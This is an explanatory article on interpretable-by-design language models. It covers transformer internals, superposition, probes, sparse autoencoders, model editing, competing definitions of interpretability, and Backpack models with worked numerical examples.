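# Language Models Designed to Be Interpretable

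## How a transformer works and why its parts are hard to read

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer contains billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these automatically, and nobody decides in advance what any one weight is for. Some researchers make models easier to read by changing the architecture or the training so that parts of the finished model stand for things a person can name, such as one sense of a word. Most interpretability researchers instead try to explain a transformer after it has been trained, which is called post-hoc interpretability. Both groups face a difficulty that comes from how an ordinary transformer turns a prompt into an answer.

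### One prompt, step by step

The example prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" comes from CounterFact, a collection of facts researchers use to test whether they can rewrite a model's knowledge. Darrieux was a French actress.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. "The" is a single token, while a rare surname like Darrieux is usually split into several. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of d numbers learned during training, where d is a few thousand in a model of moderate size. The numbers are coordinates, so an embedding is an arrow in a space of d dimensions.

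From this point on, every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer of the transformer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and both add their output to the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the vector h at a position:

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

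Attention moves information between positions. At "is", the model multiplies the running vector by a weight matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position up to and including "is" by two other matrices to get a key and a value. Each key's score is its dot product with the query (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values, using those weights. If the key at the end of "Darrieux" scores much higher than the others, most of the information that reaches "is" comes from that position. A typical layer runs dozens of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices.

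The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a vector with several times as many entries, applies a simple function to each entry, and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to d numbers. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the larger vector is the activation of one neuron.

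After the last layer, the model scores every vocabulary entry as a possible next token. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the score of token y, its logit, is the dot product of the final vector h with a row of weights W_y that belongs to y. Softmax then converts logits ℓ into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / (sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary)

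Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits of 5 for "French", 3 for "English" and 2 for "Italian". The probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The model picks or samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, so the logit is also a sum. With the rescaling step held fixed, a researcher can compute, for example, that layer 17 contributed 0.8 to the logit for "French". Working out what makes up that 0.8 is much harder, because the vector that layer 17 added is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers.

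### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a single number to push down. At each position in the training text, the model assigns some probability to the token that really comes next, and the training loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × (sum over positions i of log p(token i | all earlier tokens))

In the three-token example, the loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17, if the text continues with "French" and 2.17 if it continues with "English". Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The formula includes no term for how easily people can read the model's parts.

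Perplexity is exp(loss), the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.1 cuts perplexity by about a tenth, whatever the starting loss. Two models' losses or perplexities can be compared only on the same text and, strictly, only with the same tokenizer, because a model with longer tokens predicts more text at each step.

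### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons are the obvious place to look for readable parts. In image models, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to read. One could rotate all the stream's vectors, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different numbers in every coordinate. Neurons have a better claim than these coordinates to be natural units, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

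Elhage and colleagues tested an explanation called superposition. They treat a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to represent more than d features, with some interference between them.

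Two dimensions are enough to show the confusion in numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through a case with three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network adds up the directions of the active ones. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the others by 0.5 before ReLU is applied. If the directions were at right angles, the dot product would be 0 and the features would not affect each other's readings.

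| Active features | Stored vector | Readings along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the feature is read exactly. When two are active, each is read at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no method of reading them could distinguish this case from an input with no active features.

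The two coordinates are also polysemantic, as neurons are. The second coordinate is 0.87 when the second feature is active and −0.87 when the third is, so anyone studying that coordinate alone would see it respond to two unrelated features.

Whether representing three features in two dimensions reduces error depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1−p), giving a squared error of 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, giving an error of 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third has an expected error of p, the probability that the dropped feature is active. For features that occur once in a hundred inputs, the overlapping scheme's error is about 0.00015, some 66 times less than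 the 0.01 from dropping a feature. Overlapping has the lower error until p reaches about 0.46.

Most features of language are rare. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, hardly any tokens refer to Martin Luther King, but a model that has no direction for him will predict badly when one does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, adds that features that are frequent or that safety depends on may need cleaner directions of their own.

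Small networks learn these arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

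It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure what to generalise from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. According to their survey, nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from each cause. If superposition accounts for much of it, a design that forbids overlap has to represent fewer features or use more dimensions, which is a reason to expect it to perform somewhat worse or need more compute.

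### Working on a finished model

The simplest tool for reading a finished model is a probe. A researcher collects hidden vectors from texts that do and do not have some property, say texts in French and in other languages, and fits a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the property from the vector. If it predicts well on new texts, the vectors contain the information. The standing weakness of probes is that this doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can read a wide range of properties even from networks with random weights. They also review a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find single neurons that detect French text, then switched such neurons off. The loss rose by 8 percent in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion, so how well a neuron detected French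 was a poor guide to how much the larger model depended on it.

A probe can only look for properties that somebody thought of beforehand. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find features without such a list, by undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of one layer. From an activation h it computes z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is ReLU or something similar and z is much longer than h, and then rebuilds h as Dz + c. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and usually also the amount of activity in z, so that only a few entries are active on any given input. Each column of D is then a candidate for a feature direction, and researchers name it after the texts on which its entry is active. The columns together are called a dictionary, which can be very large. One for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which roughly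 12 million were ever active. It is hard to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. In a common test, a language model tries to predict from an entry's description where that entry will be active. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues review, froze a dictionary's directions at random values and still got a score of 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. Some causal tests do separate trained directions from frozen ones, so the result is stronger evidence against this score than against sparse autoencoders as a whole.

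Direct weight editing changes a model without first interpreting its weights. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Say an editor wants "English" instead of "French" after the Darrieux prompt. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the editor first searches for the token and layer where changing the hidden vector shifts the answer most. The token is often the last one of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". Let k be the vector that enters a weight matrix W at that place. The editor uses gradient descent to find a vector m that would make the model answer "English" if it replaced Wk, then adds a correction Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k is close to m. The results look nearly perfect under the customary tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues tried a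 refined version of ROME on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, had got wrong. It scored 0.955 when the evaluators fed in the correct answer token by token and cut the output to the right length, but 0.585 when the model had to write the answer unaided. After a thousand successive edits, the methods they tested had an average success rate of about 10 percent. Liu and colleagues found that models edited with nine recent methods also tended to answer "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". The edit seems to tie the name to the word largely regardless of the sentence between them. The problem is still open, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes generalization in the field as "far from satisfactory".

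Probes and sparse autoencoders are extra models fitted to an existing model. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe this reliance on approximations from outside the model's own computation as the basic limit of both methods. ROME intervenes in the computation itself, but it has to search for where to intervene because nothing in the weights marks where the model stores a given fact. All three methods are applied to networks that weren't trained to have readable parts. Could a model be trained so that its parts are readable without such methods?

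## What counts as interpretable by design

Researchers disagree about what makes a language model interpretable by design. Some require that a person be able to work through the whole model, while others require only that a few variables have names and that the output depends on them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized machine learning papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and proposed several definitions.

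### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives people more information about a finished model. He divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind the prediction. A list of three rules meets this standard. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a person doing one per second would need about 500 years for a single token. Simulatability doesn't depend only on the type of model, since a very long rule list can be harder to work through than a small neural network.

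Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "blood pressure over 150". A linear model whose inputs are anonymous codes doesn't meet this requirement, however small it is. Weights on familiar inputs can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity.

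Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. No such proof exists for deep networks, so no transformers meet this criterion, even those with readable parts. Later papers define the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematics can be inspected from input to output, a definition that any transformer with published weights seems to meet. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the three notions as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Lipton's definitions don't imply this, because a person can work through a three-term formula without understanding what its inputs mean.

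For a language model of useful size, that leaves decomposability, and designers usually seek it for some parts of the model only.

### Parts on the path of computation

In a survey that appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Gao and colleagues propose a test for whether a language model method is interpretable by design, which they call "intrinsic". A method passes if its interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that changes to them directly affect the output. A transformer with a probe attached fails because deleting the probe doesn't change the transformer's answers.

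Every neuron in an ordinary transformer also lies on that path. The French-detecting neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in finished models were somewhat readable, and switching them off raised the loss, but nobody had designed them. The test must therefore also require that the architecture or the training put the readable parts there. It also doesn't specify how much of the computation must pass through them. Gao and colleagues count hybrid models as intrinsic, although some information bypasses the readable parts through a side channel.

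They sort the existing designs into five families, which overlap:

- Functional transparency builds a model from operations with a plain mathematical meaning, such as a sum of curves that each depend on one variable.
- Concept alignment ties internal variables to ideas that people can name.
- Representational decomposability splits the hidden vector into parts that one can change separately, such as the word senses of a Backpack model.
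- Explicit modularization divides the network into separate modules and adds a router that picks which of them process a given input.
- Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise ordinary transformer to keep most of its weights or activations at zero, so that small circuits form.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted definition or measure of intrinsic interpretability. Researchers often measure sparsity instead, but a sparse unit can still respond to several unrelated things.

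### Guide Labs' five conditions

The most exact definition comes from Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, who built their own model, Steerling-8B, to meet it. They start from an attribution, which is a list of the amounts that different things contribute to a prediction. For named concepts it has the form

ℓ_y = (sum over concepts c of φ_c(y)) + ρ(y)

where ℓ_y is the logit of token y, φ_c(y) is the part of it that comes from concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. A model is inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions.

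| Condition | Requirement | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the attribution take part in computing the output | A transformer with a probe attached |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts, within a tolerance ξ, how far an intervention will move the logit | A model explained by gradients, where a word has a gradient near zero but deleting it reverses the answer |
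| Validity | Training covered the altered states that the interventions create | A next-token model tested with words blanked out, which never happened in its training |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description matches what the variable encodes | A model whose "sports" variable also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | A concept model that makes nearly all its predictions through the residual |

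Agreement is the condition researchers can check most directly. Suppose the concept "France" contributes 0.8 to the logit for "French". A researcher predicts that switching the concept off will lower the logit by 0.8. If the logit drops by 0.75, the model passes with a tolerance of 0.1 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. The "sports" variable shows why both kinds are necessary. Its contribution can perfectly predict the effect of switching it off, even though its name doesn't reveal that gender is part of the reason. Testing the arithmetic won't detect this problem, which is called leakage.

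The definition applies to one kind of attribution at a time. A model can qualify for its concepts and fail for its input words, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person can understand the whole model. Whether a model qualifies also depends heavily on the thresholds. With ζ at 1 percent, a model could pass even if 99 percent of its output came from the residual. Coverage also needs a convention for contributions with opposite signs. If the concepts add 3 to a logit and the residual subtracts 2, the total is 1, and the concepts account for 300 percent of it.

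Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a particular user, who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. They require that each concept mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, that the concepts fully determine the output, and that the model combine concepts only in ways the user can work through. The last requirement excludes a rule with a thousand conditions, even if each condition is clear. The Guide Labs conditions contain no such limit, so a sum over the more than 33,000 concepts in the company's library could satisfy all five. Taken strictly, the requirement that concepts determine the output would rule out the residual that Madsen and colleagues allow.

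### Rudin's argument and language

The best-known case for building interpretable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin was writing about risk scores in courts, hospitals and banks. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere and that an equally accurate interpretable model often exists, so high-stakes decisions should use the interpretable one.

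Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the behaviour of the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, so an explanation of a model people still need must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10. Even matching outputs would not show that the two models use the same information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the journalists' finding is true of their own model but not of COMPAS.

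Some post-hoc work on language models uses imitations in Rudin's sense, such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations with some error. But researchers can also intervene in the finished model itself. If they switch off one attention head on the Darrieux prompt and the logit for "French" falls by 0.8, they have measured the real model, and the result is correct for that prompt even though it explains only a small part of the answer. Gao and colleagues, who favour intrinsic designs, grant that such interventions give "stronger local faithfulness", but object that many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour. Interventions can also mislead if the altered state never occurred in training, which is the validity problem again. So Rudin's premise is sound for imitations, but it doesn't show that every explanation of a finished model is unfaithful.

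An interpretation loses information even when the model was designed to be read. The label "sports", for example, is a short description of a variable that may consist of thousands of numbers, so it will leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree with Rudin about this loss, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an interpretation is, and for which tasks and inputs. They want researchers to test designed models in the same way as post-hoc methods, because they consider inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their warning example is attention weights, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected how the model reached its predictions.

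Asking people whether an explanation helps them cannot replace these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

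Rudin's evidence that accurate interpretable models exist is strong for the data she had in mind. A program called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but an interpretable model did just as well.

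Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Because data are finite, many different models fit them about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which text lacks. Age and number of prior offences are already concepts, whereas a language model starts from tokens and has to build anything like a concept itself. Three rules can match COMPAS presumably because criminal records contain little information about who will be arrested. A language model has to store a huge number of separate facts, such as Darrieux's mother tongue, and no short formula contains them all. The Rashomon argument doesn't solve this problem. Networks with equal performance can differ a great deal inside, as Madsen and colleagues point out, but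 they may all be equally hard to read.

Rudin's work on images is closer to language modelling. She and her colleagues gave an image classifier a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so that a bird's head counts as evidence for a species because it resembles a stored head. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and accuracy stayed about the same. A deep network still computes the features that the layer compares, so only the classifier's last step is readable, whereas a person can run the whole three-rule model in their head. Any language model that supports Rudin's premise will almost certainly be interpretable only in this weaker sense. Barbiero and colleagues report that their own language models match opaque ones and call the trade-off an artefact of design, but the measured loss in performance varies from one design to another.

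Rudin suggests banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal but requires the deployer to show that no such model exists. This could work for a narrow language task, such as sorting medical notes by urgency, where one can compare two models on the same notes. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant, which has no single accuracy figure and whose developer can't know in advance which conversations will have high stakes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) adds that most companies use ready-made models because they lack the expertise to build their own interpretable ones.

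The argument includes no guidance on how much accuracy to give up when the interpretable model performs worse. Lipton worried that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care. Rudin's milder proposal avoids this difficulty by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

### Hard cases

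The final sum in an ordinary transformer splits each logit exactly into contributions from the layers. Whether these contributions pass the agreement test depends on the intervention. Suppose layer 17 contributes 0.8 to the logit for "French". If a researcher removes the layer's vector from the final sum, with the rescaling held fixed, the logit falls by exactly 0.8. If the researcher instead switches the layer off while the model is running, the later layers receive different inputs and the logit may change by a different amount. Under either intervention, the split fails on interpretation because nobody can say what layer 17's vector stands for.

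Exact splits are in fact free. For any vector v whatsoever,

h = v + (h − v), and therefore ℓ_y = v·W_y + (h − v)·W_y

where h is the final vector and W_y the row of weights for token y. Take h = (3, 1) and W_y = (1, 2), which gives a logit of 5. With v = (1, 0), the logit splits into 1 and 4. With v = (−10, 7), it splits into 4 and 1. Someone could call the second v "bananas" and announce that bananas account for 80 percent of the prediction. They could even build a step into the model that subtracts v and adds it back, which would put v on the path of computation, and removing v would then lower the logit by exactly the predicted 4.

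Neither an exact decomposition nor a large share of the logit is therefore enough on its own to show that a component represents the concept it is named after. A real "bananas" component would have to be large in texts about bananas and small elsewhere, and raising it would have to make the model more likely to write about bananas. Madsen and colleagues recognise a related problem in their own design, where the split into concepts is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the residual accounts for most of the prediction.

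A variable can also be readable while the network that computes it is not. Suppose a model has a genuine "France" variable, which adds 2 to the logit for "French" after the Darrieux prompt. A reader can see that this variable contributed to the answer "French", but not how the model got from Darrieux to France. If the variable is active by mistake, the reader can't tell why from its name. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the same problem in older designs. Neural modular networks answer a question by writing a small program, such as "find the items, filter them, take the largest number", which anyone can read. But each step is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the "filter" step really filters. Such models fail Lipton's decomposability, which covers every calculation, but they can pass the tests of Gao and colleagues and of Guide Labs, which cover only the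 parts that the designer claims are readable.

A sparse autoencoder can be a post-hoc tool or part of a model's design, depending on how engineers use it. It is post-hoc if it runs beside a finished model. If an engineer splices it in, so that later layers receive the reconstruction Dz + c instead of the original activation h, its features become part of the computation, but the reconstruction error changes the model's output. Adding the error back restores the output but also brings back the trivial split h = v + (h − v), with v = Dz + c.

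A third option is to make a dictionary part of the model's own training. Gao and colleagues describe two such designs and class both as intrinsic. Codebook Features learns a list of vectors together with the model and replaces hidden vectors with combinations of a few entries from the list. CoCoMix takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder already fitted to another model. It trains the new model to predict these concepts and mixes the predictions into the new model's hidden vectors. Training makes the units in such models part of the computation, but someone still has to work out afterwards what each unit means, and that description can be wrong in the same ways as any post-hoc label.

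Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is output and doesn't label any component of the network. Lipton classes verbal explanations as post-hoc, including the ones people give for their own decisions. Chains of thought are harder to classify than most explanations because each written token goes back into the model as input, so changing the text can change the answer. Read literally, the path-of-computation test might count them as interpretable by design. But standard training does nothing to ensure that a sentence's meaning matches its effect on the answer. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave plausible reasons that had not produced the answer, and they count this as a failure of agreement. In such a model, deleting a step the text describes as essential may leave the answer unchanged.

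### Units, connections and contributions

Designers can aim to make a model's units, the connections between them, or each unit's contribution to the output readable. A readable unit is a neuron, variable or vector with one meaning that a person can state and check. Connections are readable if a person can trace which units affect which others, and this usually requires few connections. A contribution is readable if a person can calculate how much the unit adds to each logit and confirm the figure by changing the unit.

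A model can have any of these properties without the others. The French-detecting neurons were fairly readable, but their effect on the larger model's predictions was small and hard to foresee. The layers of an ordinary transformer make exact contributions to the logits but don't have a meaning. In a Backpack, each sense vector adds directly to the prediction, but an opaque transformer computes each sense's weight. Steerling-8B has named units with exact contributions, but it also relies on an opaque transformer to compute them. In a transformer with very few connections, a researcher can follow the path from one neuron to the next but still has to find out what the neurons respond to.

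## Predictions as sums of word senses: the Backpack

A Backpack is a language model that predicts the next token from a weighted sum of fixed vectors, each of which belongs to one word. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues designed it in *Backpack Language Models* (2023) so that changing one word's vectors would have a predictable effect in every text containing that word. An ordinary transformer has no single place to make such a change, because the vector at a word's position is different in every sentence. The name plays on the older "bag of words" models, which add up word vectors without regard to order, while a Backpack's weights depend on word order.

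### From sense vectors to logits

Each token x in the vocabulary has k sense vectors C₁(x), …, C_k(x). Each vector is a list of d numbers that stays the same in every text. Hewitt and colleagues used 16 senses in most of their models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that makes about 800,000 sense vectors, and at d = 768 a table of them would hold more than 617 million numbers. The model instead computes the vectors from the token's embedding, using a small feed-forward network that all tokens share, so no such table has to be trained.

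A transformer then reads the text and sets the weights. For each sense number s, one attention operation gives a weight to every position j up to the current position i:

α_sij = softmax over j of (query_si · key_sj)

For any one s, the weights are never negative and sum to one over the positions. The model uses them to add up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, and takes the dot product of the sum with the output weights W_y of each possible next token y:

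o_i = sum over j ≤ i and s of α_sij C_s(x_j)

ℓ_y = W_y · o_i

Both steps are linear, with no rescaling between them, so the logit is also a sum with one term per sense and position:

ℓ_y = sum over j ≤ i and s of α_sij × (W_y · C_s(x_j))

The part in brackets is the projection of the sense vector onto token y. It depends only on x_j and y, and the rest of the text affects the term only through α_sij, which can't be negative. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) explains that context therefore determines how important a sense is but not what it means. Listing the tokens with the highest projections for a sense shows which tokens it will favour in any text, though not how strongly. This applies only to logits, because softmax makes a sense's effect on a token's probability depend on all the other terms too.

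### A two-word example

Suppose the text is "river bank" and the only possible next tokens are "erosion", "loan" and "holiday". Each word has two senses, and each vector has two numbers. The output weights are (1, 0) for "erosion", (0, 1) for "loan" and (−1, 1) for "holiday".

Suppose the attention scores for sense 1 at the position of "bank" are 1.39 for "river" and 0 for "bank". Softmax turns them into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For sense 2, the two scores are equal, so each word gets a weight of 0.5.

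| Sense | Vector | Projection onto "erosion", "loan", "holiday" | Weight | Contribution to the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river", sense 1 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.8 | 1.6, 0, −1.6 |
| "bank", sense 1 | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 2 | 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |
| "river", sense 2 | (0, −2) | 0, −2, −2 | 0.5 | 0, −1, −1 |
| "bank", sense 2 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Sum | (2.1, 0.4), after weighting | | | 2.1, 0.4, −1.7 |

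The probabilities are about 83 percent for "erosion", 15 percent for "loan" and 2 percent for "holiday". Adding up the last column gives the same logits as multiplying the summed vector (2.1, 0.4) by the output weights.

If a researcher sets the weight of sense 1 of "river" to zero, the logit for "erosion" falls by exactly 1.6. Guide Labs requires this agreement between an attribution and an intervention. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, using trained Backpacks with about 70 million weights. At 300 positions in Wikipedia text, they removed each of the ten largest contributions one at a time, and the logit changed by the predicted amount to within about one part in a million. When they added a small nonlinear network after the sum, the predictions were off by a median of 48 percent.

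Deleting the word "river" from the text has a different effect. Only "bank" is left, so softmax gives both of its senses a weight of 1, and the logits become 1, 4 and 3. The logit for "loan" rises by 3.6, although "river" had contributed only −1 to it. The contributions correctly predict the effect of removing a sense from the sum, but not the effect of editing the text, because the transformer computes new weights for the edited text.

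### Two older models as special cases

The "continuous bag of words" version of word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, predicts a missing word from its n neighbours by averaging their vectors. It is equivalent to a Backpack with one sense per word and every weight fixed at 1/n. Averaging ignores word order, so "river bank" and "bank river" lead to the same prediction.

A single attention layer applied directly to embeddings is also a Backpack. Each attention head s provides one sense, C_s(x) = O_s V_s x, where x is a token's embedding and V_s and O_s are the head's value and output matrices. This doesn't extend to a whole transformer, because from the second layer on, the heads receive vectors that already contain information from other tokens. The feed-forward layers don't fit the Backpack form either.

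Skianis and colleagues extracted similar senses from the heads of an ordinary trained transformer and compared them with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The best of these senses had a correlation of 0.32 with the ratings, compared with 0.44 for the best sense learned by their own version of the Backpack. Rebuilding the transformer's output from the extracted senses alone left a relative error of 0.85, so the senses missed most of the transformer's computation.

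### What the senses came to encode

No one specifies what a Backpack's senses should mean. Hewitt and colleagues looked at the tokens with the highest projections and found that the same sense number often had a similar role across many words. They suggest this may come from the feed-forward network that all tokens share.

| Sense | Role, as Hewitt and colleagues describe it | Some of the highest-scoring tokens |
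|---|---|---|
| 3 | Next word piece | "pizza": cutter, maker; "interest": rate, groups |
| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | "Apple": macOS, Siri; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | Relatedness | "tasty": culinary, delicious; "quickly": quick, fast |
| 14 | Objects of verbs, and nouns that modify nouns | "build": bridges, wall; "appreciate": nuance, beauty |

These senses are closer to different ways a word helps predict later text than to dictionary definitions, and Hewitt and colleagues describe them in terms of "predictive utility". For instance, one sense of many profession nouns carried a gender stereotype.

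The lists are also less tidy than the labels. Sense 9 of "science" scores "religion" highest, but its top five include the fragments "rology" and "nec". Every sense scores every token in the vocabulary, so five examples show only a tiny part of its scores. Like a neuron, a sense vector can also be polysemantic, combining different meanings of an ambiguous word. In a Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained using the original design, the two senses most specific to "rock" both combined geology with music, with "punk" next to "shale" in one and "bedrock" in the other.

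Word-similarity tests give a less selective picture. They check whether the similarity of words' vectors ranks pairs of words in the same order as human ratings do. Hewitt and colleagues compared the senses of their 170-million-weight Backpack with the vocabulary embeddings of GPT-J-6B, an open transformer with 6 billion weights. They also tried a strict measure that counts two words as similar only if they are similar in all 16 senses. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

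| Vectors | SimLex-999 (similarity) | SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | RG-65 (relatedness) | WordSim-353 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Transformer with 124 million weights | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, least similar sense | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |

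Sense 12 did better than GPT-J's embeddings on every test except RG-65, which has only 65 pairs. Sense 14 did best on verbs, which fits its role. Skianis and colleagues retested the released model and found the same pattern, with scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher. They attributed the difference to vocabulary coverage and to choosing the best sense for each test.

The comparison somewhat favors the Backpack, since a researcher can pick from 16 senses per word but has only one embedding per word in GPT-J. It also leaves out the vectors that GPT-J computes in context, which account for most of a transformer's computation. The result is good evidence that the senses contain a lot of information about word meaning, but it isn't evidence that a small Backpack represents word meaning better than a model 35 times its size.

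### The number of senses

Hewitt and colleagues also trained medium-sized Backpacks with different numbers of senses, for half the usual number of steps.

| Senses per token | Perplexity | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6 | 74.3 million |
| 4 | 29.3 | 75.6 million |
| 16 | 26.0 | 80.5 million |
| 64 | 24.1 | 100.2 million |

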